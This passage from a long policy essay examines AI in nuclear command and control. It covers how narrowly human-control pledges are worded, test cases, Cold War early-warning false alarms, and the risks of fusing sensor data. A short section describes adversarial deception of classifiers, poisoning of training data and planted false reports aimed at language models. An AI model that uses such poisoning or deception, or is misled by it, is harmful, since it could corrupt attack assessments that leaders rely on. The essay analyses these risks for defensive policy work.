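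The wording of 80/23 gives these governments a better reason to object than the one they offered. The resolution covers NC3 systems as a whole, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision and the Western formula only "critical" actions. Some NC3 systems must work automatically to be useful. Suppose software reroutes a message around a damaged communications link in a fraction of a second. No person approves the change, but officers designed the software, monitor it and can switch it off. It is unclear whether that counts as "human control and oversight" of the system, so a cautious government lawyer might well advise against signing.

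However, neither Russia nor the Western three complained about this difference in scope in their explanations. Russia objected to a reference in the NPT drafts to human control over nuclear weapons, even though it listed no command systems and was close to what Britain has promised since 2022. This also counts against scope as the reason for Russia's opposition.

France, Britain and the United States said they wanted to keep the benefits of AI and objected that the resolution recognised too few of them. That reason deserves some weight, and India made a similar point about NC3 in particular. But it can't explain a vote against the resolution by itself. Australia and Switzerland also wanted the text to recognise more of AI's possible benefits, and they voted in favour. Japan had the same concern and abstained. The resolution already mentions benefits for verifying disarmament, and it leaves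 governments free to use AI in NC3 under human control. France, Britain and the United States must have had another objection, or cared far more about recognising AI's benefits than their allies did.

The resolution's sponsorship may have been part of the reason. The UN General Assembly's entry for the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as its first sponsors, and all six belong to the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which the three Western governments reject. The resolution doesn't mention that treaty, but all three of its substantive paragraphs refer to the period before the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. Their own promises also create expectations, but a government can reword its own promise whenever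 it likes.

Sethi and Samudra suggest that nuclear-armed states are keeping human control back as a bargaining chip for future negotiations. Their evidence is mostly the timing, since the NPT passage was dropped only months after the vote on 80/23. That evidence is weak, and France, Britain and the United States have repeatedly made the promise without asking for anything in return. China also joined the Lima affirmation without any known concession. These states could still be holding back something more valuable, such as a binding treaty or inspections, but neither the resolution nor the NPT drafts called for those. The explanation fits Russia somewhat better, because its statements are vaguer and it has more left to concede.

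No single motive explains the positions of all nine governments. Russia's stated objections to the forum and to undefined terms fit its behaviour fairly well. The three Western governments were most likely motivated by a mixture of concern about loose wording, distrust of the sponsors and a wish to keep their options open on AI. A joint P5 statement limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons would avoid most of these objections, and four of the five could sign it without changing their policy, but it would not cover the use of AI in warning, assessment and advice.

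## What counts as part of the decision

A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons is easy to sign, partly because it leaves out so much. How much it leaves out depends on where the decision begins and ends, which the nuclear-armed governments have never agreed on.

### The narrow and the wide reading

On the narrow reading, the norm covers only the choice to use nuclear weapons. A human must make that choice, and no machine may launch a weapon without it. The norm does not cover how that person came to believe an attack was under way, or who or what wrote the options. The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" in the Lima sentence supports this reading.

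On the wide reading, a human must also control and take part in every action critical to informing that choice or carrying it out. This reading is based on the words "all actions critical to informing and executing" in the 2022 working paper by Britain, France and the United States.

Officials sometimes move between the narrow and broad readings. In February 2026 a senior US defence official gave the narrow one, telling the Washington Post that the policy was still to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" (*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Three months later, in its report to the NPT conference, the US promised a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions as well. The official was answering a journalist, so the omission may mean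 nothing. Campaigners also blur the difference. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the American, French, British and Chinese statements as promises about the "ultimate decision to launch", which is accurate for China's but understates the other three.

Even the scope of the word "decision" is unsettled. US doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, lists "decision-making" as one of five functions of nuclear command and defines it as "the assessment, review, and consultation" for using nuclear weapons. An American officer who applied this definition to the Lima sentence would include the emergency conference as well as the president's choice, but nothing suggests that China agreed to that reading.

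Other countries draw the boundary elsewhere, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while a separate executive council supplies the inputs, so the narrow reading would cover only the political council. The separation is harder to make in Russia, where nuclear doctrine includes receiving data on missile launches among the steps that bear on nuclear use. If a machine certified that data, it would already have settled part of the question of whether to use nuclear weapons.

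### "Critical", "informing", "involvement" and "control"

The wide reading depends heavily on the word "critical", and Su and colleagues found that no state had fully set out which actions the word covers. The preamble of UN resolution 80/23 comes close to giving an example when it mentions "the most sensitive and critical stages such as decision to launch". But if "critical" means stages like the decision to launch, the wide reading becomes closer to the narrow one.

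Another possibility is to borrow from the debate on autonomous conventional weapons, where the International Committee of the Red Cross treats selecting and attacking targets as a weapon's critical functions. A nuclear norm limited to these functions would cover a model that ranks strike options but not one that translates intercepted messages, even if a mistranslation set off the crisis.

A Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) produced a more practical test. Presenters worried more about AI outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a method from the regulation of nuclear power stations. They start from an error, such as an AI system reporting a nonexistent threat, and trace how other systems could correct the data or operators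 could check the source. In this method, the risk is the probability that every safeguard fails.

These ideas suggest a workable definition, in which an action is critical if an error in it could change the leader's choice and later steps would probably not catch the error in time. No government has adopted this definition, but it fits the norm's purpose, and the verdicts below use it.

"Informing" could mean preparing material for the decision or producing anything whose content reaches the leader. Only the broader meaning covers the machine-written summary in the earlier example of an analyst with no nuclear duties. The broader meaning also suits a norm about errors better, because a false sentence does the same damage whether or not it was written for the decision.

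"Control" requires more than "involvement", which means only that a person takes part. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons that lists what governments think an operator needs, including enough information about the system and the situation, room to exercise judgement, and the ability to interrupt or switch off the machine. An officer who reads a model's summary aloud is involved in informing the president, but to control that step, the officer would need the underlying reports and the authority to change the summary. The working paper calls for both control and involvement, so a person's mere presence should not be enough.

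However, "control and involvement" must leave room for a good deal of automation, unless the three governments were already breaking their own policy in 2022. They described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", and computers have processed data from warning satellites for decades. Shanahan also notes that the working paper never mentions AI.

### Seven test cases

In each case below, the president makes the final choice and can ignore the model. A task is "covered" if the norm applies to it, whether or not the norm forbids it.

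| What the model does | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Translates an intercepted message | Not covered | Covered if the message could change the choice and nobody is likely to recheck it |
| Summarises intelligence for the president's briefer | Not covered | Covered |
| Ranks strike options | Not covered | Covered |
| Forecasts the adversary's reply | Not covered | Covered |
| Drafts the order a human signs | Not covered, if the order matches the choice | Covered, as part of executing |
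| Recommends doing nothing | Not covered | Covered |
| Helps shoot down an incoming missile | Not covered, unless the interceptor is nuclear | Interception not covered; tracking data covered if the president's advisers rely on it |

The translation is the most awkward case for the wide reading. Most intercepted messages are unimportant, but suppose one shows that a missile launch is part of an exercise, and the model drops the word "exercise". The translation has become critical, and nobody could have known that when the model produced it. Having a linguist read the original would satisfy the norm, but no agency has enough linguists to do that for every message, which is why an agency would want the model.

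The model's summary more clearly counts as part of the decision, because the briefer is one of the last people to speak before the president chooses. The briefer can spot a strange claim fairly easily, but finding an omission is much harder because it means going back to the reports the summary was supposed to replace. Keeping control over this step therefore uses up some of the time the model saved.

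Ranking options comes closer to choosing. The president may pick the third option, but under time pressure the first has an advantage, and the president may never see an option that the model ranked twentieth. Peter Asaro, a scholar of autonomous weapons, makes a similar point in Scientific American about Lavender and Gospel, Israeli military systems that reportedly use AI to generate long target lists for a human to approve. He thinks such systems have essentially automated targeting, even if they fall outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. Nuclear planners work with far fewer options, so they have a better chance of reviewing each one.

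A forecast of the adversary's reply may influence a president more than anything else on the list. A limited strike looks very different if a model puts the chance that the adversary will back down at 80 per cent rather than 20. Unlike a translation, which a linguist can compare with the original, a forecast can't be checked until after the event. Human forecasters have the same problem, but the president can ask them what they would expect to see if they were wrong. A model can answer that question too, but its answer may not reflect how it arrived at the number. The wide reading of "decision" covers the forecast, but it is unclear what controlling the forecast would involve beyond having an analyst who is prepared to defend it.

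The president has already chosen a plan when a model drafts the order. If the draft names the wrong plan and the signer misses it, the forces will carry out a strike that no human decided on, which violates even the narrow reading. A careful check should prevent that, since the message is only about 150 characters long. Congress also addressed this stage in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, it said AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. The provision doesn't mention the use of AI to inform those decisions.

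The norm's wording covers a model even when it recommends doing nothing. A decision not to strike is still a decision "concerning nuclear weapons employment", and the American versions expressly include decisions to end nuclear use. Some people would exempt such a model because they think it serves the norm's purpose of preventing nuclear war. But nobody knows what a model will recommend until it answers, so an exemption for cautious advice would in practice admit a model that might advise a strike.

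### The missile-defence hypothetical

The seventh case comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, would the company refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons?

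The Washington Post published a similar account three days later. A defence official told the paper that the question concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile, and characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. There may have been two conversations, because the accounts describe different missiles and Albergotti dates the exchange to early December 2025, while the Post's official dates it to January 2026. Michael later said on the record that the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

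The nuclear weapon in this hypothetical belongs to the attacker. Neither account describes anyone proposing that Claude help decide whether to fire American nuclear weapons. US interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, so shooting down the missile with one is not nuclear use, and both readings would allow it even if Claude fired the interceptor without anyone's approval. Russia's interceptors around Moscow reportedly carry nuclear warheads, so firing one would be nuclear use and both readings would apply.

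The wide reading becomes relevant when missile-defence data reaches the president's advisers. To hit a missile, a defence system has to judge how many objects are coming, which are decoys and where the warheads will land. The advisers want to know the same things. If Claude concludes that four warheads are heading for missile fields in Montana, it can guide an interceptor with that conclusion without falling under the norm, but under the wide reading the norm applies once an officer repeats the conclusion on the conference call. A company or ministry that approved "missile defence" as a single use could easily overlook this.

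### The argument for extending the norm upstream

The argument for the wide reading starts from the fact that leaders depend on other people's reports. A president has not seen the missile or the adversary's orders, and decides based on what advisers say about them.

The next premise is that whoever shapes the information and the options also shapes the choice. If an assessment wrongly describes a military exercise as preparation for an attack, or a list of options leaves out waiting, the president may freely choose something that a better briefing would have ruled out. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative made this point to the Post, saying that what matters is how far AI will affect the human decision. The premise is plausible, but there is less evidence about the size of the effect. The European Leadership Network (2026) gave participants in a simulated nuclear crisis AI-assisted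 inputs and treated those inputs as an active influence on the group. But the organisers had designed the tools to provoke reflection, so the simulation illustrates the premise more than it tests it.

For the argument to apply today, AI must also already be doing a significant share of this shaping. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for planning and intelligence analysis in Iran. That was a conventional war, but nuclear decisions involve the same general kind of staff work.

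The last premise is probably right that a norm limited to the choice protects little at present, because it forbids something that nobody plans to do, but such a norm may matter more later. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* supports the premise, arguing that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine and that the danger lies in AI making humans more likely to start a war. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That judgement depends on technology, which changes, so the narrow promise may restrain someone later even if it requires nobody to give anything up today.

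These premises show that the narrow norm leaves a large gap, but not that a norm on AI should fill it, because allies, spies and newspapers also shape a president's choice. The hidden influence that Shanahan warns about is a good reason to treat AI differently. A president who distrusts a particular agency can discount its reports, but nobody can discount a model's part in a briefing without knowing about it.

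The same reasoning also applies to some software outside the wide reading. In 2024 the Arms Control Association described how AI software that plans conventional strikes might use poor data and pick a target that also serves the adversary's nuclear command. The adversary could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. The 2022 formula does not obviously cover this software, because the decision it informs is conventional, even though the resulting strike could provoke a nuclear decision by the adversary.

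### Objections

Many rules work even though some cases are hard to classify. This one would clearly cover a model that ranks strike options but not one that schedules lorry repairs. Critics can reply that nobody could draw the line between such cases. Claude has run on classified networks inside software from Palantir, a defence contractor, and Scientific American raises the worry that nobody at Anthropic could say exactly where analysis ended and targeting began. The path from an intelligence report to a nuclear decision is longer, so the line should be even harder to draw there. For cases such as the translation, a government could require a person to check whatever reaches the nuclear conference against the sources, regardless of the task the model performed. That would work in a slow crisis, but not when there are only ten minutes to decide.

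Verification is a more serious difficulty because, as Saltini and Pan point out, there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. Even the narrow promise is hard to verify, since no Chinese inspector will ever listen in on an American nuclear conference. The wide promise is harder still, because a language model on an analyst's computer leaves nothing for a satellite or an inspector to find. This is a strong objection to a treaty based on the wide reading, but a weaker one to a rule that a government applies to its own staff, such as the disclosure of generative AI that Shanahan proposes, which would be worth having even if no rival did the same.

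Others fear losing useful tools. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests that AI could reduce false alarms and missed attacks, search for weaknesses in a country's own command systems, and improve verification of arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds planning and predictive maintenance. If the norm ruled out all these uses, it might increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The wide reading doesn't rule them out, but people who hoped it would keep language models away from nuclear decisions see that as a flaw.

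### What even the wide reading allows

The 2022 formula requires a human to control and take part in each critical action, but it does not forbid a model from taking part too. In a crisis, models could translate the intercepts, write the summary, forecast the reply, rank the options and draft the order, while a competent officer checked and approved each piece of work. Every step would satisfy the wide reading, although a machine would have composed nearly every sentence the president heard. Even if the officers approved the work without really checking it, they would still be involved, and the government could still say that it kept its promise. Saltini and Pan warn that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without a measurable limit on the risk of an accidental launch.

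Britain, France and the United States seem to understand their promise in this permissive way, since the statement France delivered for all three at the UN both defended the benefits of AI and repeated the promise.

A norm that kept models out would need different wording. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed in July 2026 that governments should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new targets once a nuclear war has begun. This rule would probably exclude a model that ranks strike options, even if officers reviewed its work carefully, but it would still allow models to translate and summarize. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, the Rome Declaration of 2026 calls for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command. Such a treaty would cover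 more systems than Kimball's rule, but governments would first have to agree on what "reckless" means, and they have not yet agreed on a definition of "critical".

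## Early warning and attack assessment

A mistake in attack assessment could probably do more harm than one at any other stage before the decision, because a president who hears that missiles are on the way has only minutes to learn that the warning is false. The United States guards against such mistakes mainly by checking one kind of sensor against another. AI could make each sensor more accurate but the overall warning less reliable if it merges the sensors' reports before anyone has compared them.

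### How a warning is produced

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes how STRATCOM divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means noticing an event, such as a missile launch, against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from the event's position and direction whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means telling the command centres. The instruction admits that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. It dates from 2011 and STRATCOM may have replaced it, but this limit probably still applies.

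The reason is that a sensor set to filter out every doubtful signal will eventually filter out a missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the satellites of the time compared each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere look similar, so duty officers often held conferences to assess them. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences on events that were not threatening launches, and 78 on events that might have been. Senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined only if the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, which happened four times between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers had never called the highest level of conference, which brings in the president.

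The main safeguard is to compare infrared and radar data, a practice called dual phenomenology. It works because few natural events can cause a false alarm in both a sensor that detects heat and one that detects echoes from solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume, but it doesn't give a radar echo that climbs towards North America. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared sensor would not have confirmed that attack, because the moon has no rocket plume.

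Shorter-range missiles in a regional war arrive so quickly that commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one, and they knowingly accept more false alarms than they would in warning of long-range missiles. Hayes points out that the same satellites supply both kinds of warning. A report good enough to send soldiers into a shelter is therefore not good enough for a president considering nuclear use, even if the two kinds of report look alike.

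### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed what looked like an all-out Soviet attack on American command centres, bombers and missile fields (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Officers called a threat assessment conference and launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Nobody established exactly how this happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD afterwards moved its testing to a separate site,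 which cost $16 million.

The best-known story from this period is about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In the version told by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. On either date, the false alarm ended because other sensors didn't confirm it.

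A faulty component in a communications computer caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The component began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Early on 3 June, the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

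The officers on duty suspected a false alarm from the start. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), that the same display boards also carried indications from the satellites and radars, and these were blank. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. At one point a screen showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. The fault came back on 6 June, and a software change meant to catch it did not identify it immediately.

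Two-sensor confirmation alone could not have prevented either American failure, because the satellites and radars were working properly and the false data entered the warning system downstream of them. Officers could catch the errors because they could still check the direct sensor data. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare that data with NORAD's version, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

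Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. That seems right for those nights, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the same alarms might have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post also took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

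On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported one missile launch and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into an infrared satellite. The satellite viewed the base at a grazing angle, which normally reduced background sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite lined up.

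Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose centre had to validate such warnings, judged that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. A wrong judgement would not necessarily have led to a launch, because the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added another infrared satellite that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so the same reflection could not cause a false alarm on both at once.

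Petrov's reasoning is hard to automate safely. It relied on a belief about American strategy that no sensor could supply, and it would have been wrong if the United States had launched a limited strike. The 1980 errors were easier to judge because the data looked faulty, whereas people had designed the 1979 data to look like an attack. An AI system trained on realistic simulations could easily make mistakes like the one in 1979, producing plausible numbers in a plausible order.

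### How much a second alarm is worth

An example with hypothetical numbers shows why the sensors must be independent. Suppose that on any occasion when the system might raise an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after one alarm, from the satellite:

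(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

In ten million such occasions there are 100 attacks, and the satellite detects 99 of them. It also gives about 10,000 false alarms because so many occasions involve no attack, so only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms are real.

The radar then checks those roughly 10,100 cases. It confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks. If its errors are unrelated to the satellite's, it gives a false alarm in 10 of the 10,000 false cases. Both sensors therefore report an attack in 108 cases, of which 98, or about 91%, are real.

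But if one AI system processes both streams of data, its radar report may only repeat what it concluded from the satellite. All 10,000 false alarms would then come with a matching second report, so the probability of an attack would stay near 1%. An officer would see two reports of an attack in either case, and could not tell from the reports alone whether the probability was 91% or 1%.

Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap matters:

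| Evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm, radar sees nothing when it should | 0.01% |
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% |
| Both alarms, independent errors | 91% |
| Both alarms, but 1 in 100 false satellite alarms also causes a false radar alarm | 50% |
| Both alarms, but 1 in 10 false satellite alarms also causes a false radar alarm | 9% |
| Second report only repeats the first | 1% |

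The starting probability matters just as much. If a crisis has raised it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a single alarm is enough to raise the probability of an attack to 91%. The starting probability comes from intelligence about the adversary's intentions, which is the kind of material a language model might summarise. A model could therefore distort an attack assessment without handling any sensor data.

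### American, Chinese and Russian programmes

Most of the public American work aims to sort signals more accurately. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, or detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor. The June 1980 fault seems like a good case for such a tool, though that month's software fix failed, which is a reason for some caution.

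The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit set out a more ambitious plan in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals that closed in September 2026. The unit wants software that combines radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the user within five seconds, ideally two. Alerts should come with confidence scores and support analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and fully automatic workflows.

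The request does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as a missile defence project, though such data can also reach the president's advisers. The unit asks for "data provenance", a record of where each piece of data came from. An officer could use that record to check whether an alert rests on one sensor or two, but is unlikely to manage this within five seconds.

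The amount of data is also growing. The Pentagon is developing a constellation of at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites to detect and track missiles, according to GAO (2026). People can't watch that many feeds unaided, so some automation is unavoidable. Still, Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3.

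China is the more worrying case on the available evidence. The Pentagon believes China has the radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles in time to strike back before they land. China could therefore require two-sensor confirmation, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't. They cite several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that use machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors into one verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Some Chinese experts hope AI will reduce false alarms without slowing the response.

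Fusion smooths out noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails. However, Richter and Tom warn that a fused verdict can make it hard to trace a detection back to separate sensors, and that officers short of time may trust a confident verdict instead of waiting for two separate confirmations. In the example, they could act on a 1% warning believing it was a 91% one.

Richter and Tom infer this mostly from technical papers, which may not match what the Chinese military operates, and they admit that no outsider can be confident. Chinese writers also know the danger. In 2021 an expert writing in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom would be more reassured by evidence that fused results only advise the officers, or that separate algorithms assess the data from each kind of sensor.

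It is unclear how much Russia uses AI in its warning system. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that Russia had changed its hardware and software to filter out rare reflections and had built up a large record of natural events that confuse satellites. This record would be useful for training a classifier, but its existence doesn't show that anyone has trained one on it.

### Classifiers and language models in warning

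Engineers can count a classifier's errors, and they can also keep satellite and radar confirmations separate by running a different classifier on each type of data. The classifiers also need separate training data, because two systems trained on the same flawed simulation may make the same mistake.

A language model would be used later in the process, to describe an event in words, relate it to intelligence or explain why a classifier gave it a high score. None of the public American or Chinese programmes described above clearly uses a language model, but the Defense Innovation Unit wants software that reads intelligence reports, which could well include one. Testers would find it harder to measure a false-alarm rate for a language model than for a classifier, because a description can be accurate in every word and still mislead. "Two missiles, possibly part of an exercise" would do so if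 the model left out that the radar detected nothing.

Double counting is a particular danger. STRATCOM's warning network sends the same message along a fast path and a slower, more durable one, and then has to delete the duplicate. STRATCOM's instruction also lists reporting one missile under two track numbers as an error. The system needs rules to catch these mistakes even though they are simple and the message formats are identifiable. A language model that reads a satellite alert, an intelligence summary of the same alert and an ally's message about it might describe them as three sources that agree. It might also drop the label that marks a regional report as provisional.

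A model's explanation is not evidence either. If an officer asks why the system reported an attack, the model can persuasively justify a false alarm using the same data that caused it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is right. In 1980 the officers did not need an explanation because they looked at the sensor display and saw that it was blank.

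### Scarce data and deception

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real example to train or test on. They have data from test launches, but these usually involve a few missiles on familiar routes. Even real launches can be misread. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise led to a threat assessment conference because one of the four missiles seemed, early in its flight, to be on a path that could reach the United States.

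Simulation can supply some of the missing training data, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours suppliers that can generate synthetic data. But a system trained on simulated attacks learns what its designers think an attack looks like. It may miss an attack that looks different, or mistake an unusual exercise for a real attack.

The same shortage limits testing. As a rough statistical rule, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that a sensor misses no more than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 300 realistic attacks without a miss. To show that two sensors give a false alarm together no more than once in a million occasions, as the example assumes, they would need about three million occasions without a joint false alarm. Engineers can't easily prove independence from the record, so they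 have to keep the two systems apart and argue for independence based on the design.

An adversary may also try to deceive the sensors by lighting a heat source that resembles a missile plume, hiding a real plume, or transmitting false radar echoes. Learned classifiers add another weakness, since researchers have repeatedly shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Deceiving an infrared satellite and a radar in the same way at the same moment is much harder than deceiving either one alone. But if both feed one model, the adversary may only need to fool that model.

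Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. A state could change how its test missiles burn so that its rivals' classifiers learn the wrong signature. An insider or hacker could tamper with the training files, and someone could plant false reports where a language model will read them. It is not publicly known whether any government has tried to poison a nuclear warning system.

A state planning a first strike would want its victim to see nothing, while a third party might want to provoke a war by faking an attack. A subtler aim would be to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing them. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June errors well could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. A good AI filter might help officers recognize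 such an attack, but one that had learned to dismiss stray data could make them more likely to miss it.

### Whether to allow AI in warning

Congress considers AI acceptable and useful in early warning. According to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping decisions on nuclear use under human judgement. Encode is a campaign group that lobbied for the provision and helped develop it, so it has a reason to present the provision favourably. The support for AI in warning is also only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, while the act's operative clause concerns nuclear safeguards. Congress's view is still reasonable for classifiers. If software cuts each sensor's false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and the sensors stay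 independent, an alarm from two sensors at once becomes far more trustworthy.

Others would allow AI only under strict conditions. Agahi wants it to be proven reliable, with safeguards that keep it supporting human judgement, because deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that a system may lack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control is meaningful if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. It adds that developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. It therefore wants governments to include AI in fail-safe reviews, which are independent checks on the safety of nuclear systems.

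The strictest position is to keep AI out of warning altogether. The best argument for it is that attacks are too rare to test the system against, and a mistake could be too harmful to learn from. Exclusion would also be simpler to follow than a list of conditions that officers might relax under pressure. Hayes's account of regional warning includes a precedent for this worry, in which an operator has to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

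A total ban on machine learning in early warning probably goes too far. Computers have matched infrared signatures since before 1980, and a ban would have to distinguish that software from a learned classifier that does the same job better. It could also leave officers with unnecessary false alarms. The case for banning a language model that assesses the attack is much stronger, because such a model is harder to test and officers can read the sensor displays without it. A sensible middle course would allow a separate classifier for each sensor, show officers the unfused data, and never count a language model's summary as confirmation.

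The existing promises do little to require any of this. Only the promises by the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan about "informing" the decision clearly cover attack assessment, because few errors are more critical than a false report of an attack. On the narrow reading, the Biden-Xi affirmation and India's statement do not cover it. China's white paper is about weapons systems, and a warning satellite is not a weapons system. Russia's statements are too vague to show whether they apply. UN resolution 80/23 covers warning, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

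So the country that outside analysts consider least likely to require two sensors to agree has made no promise that clearly covers warning. The wider promise requires human control over critical actions but doesn't mention independent sensors. An officer could satisfy it by carefully reviewing a fused verdict, even one that rested on a single satellite. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with one another as a minimum first step. If China and the United States did so, each could at least learn whether the other waits for a second sensor.

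## When a human decision amounts to human control

An officer who approves a fused warning without knowing that it came from a single satellite has made a human decision but had little control over the result. Control is formal if nothing happens until a person approves it, and effective if that person also understands the situation, could decide otherwise and has time to do so. Formal control is probably enough to satisfy the official promises, even on the wide reading of them.

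### Conditions for effective control

The distinction between meaningful and perfunctory control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 drew it. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply it to systems that only give advice. They would require decision-makers to be able to judge whether the system has read its data correctly, form a considered view of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its output. Otherwise, they argue, the person provides only a "procedural façade of control".

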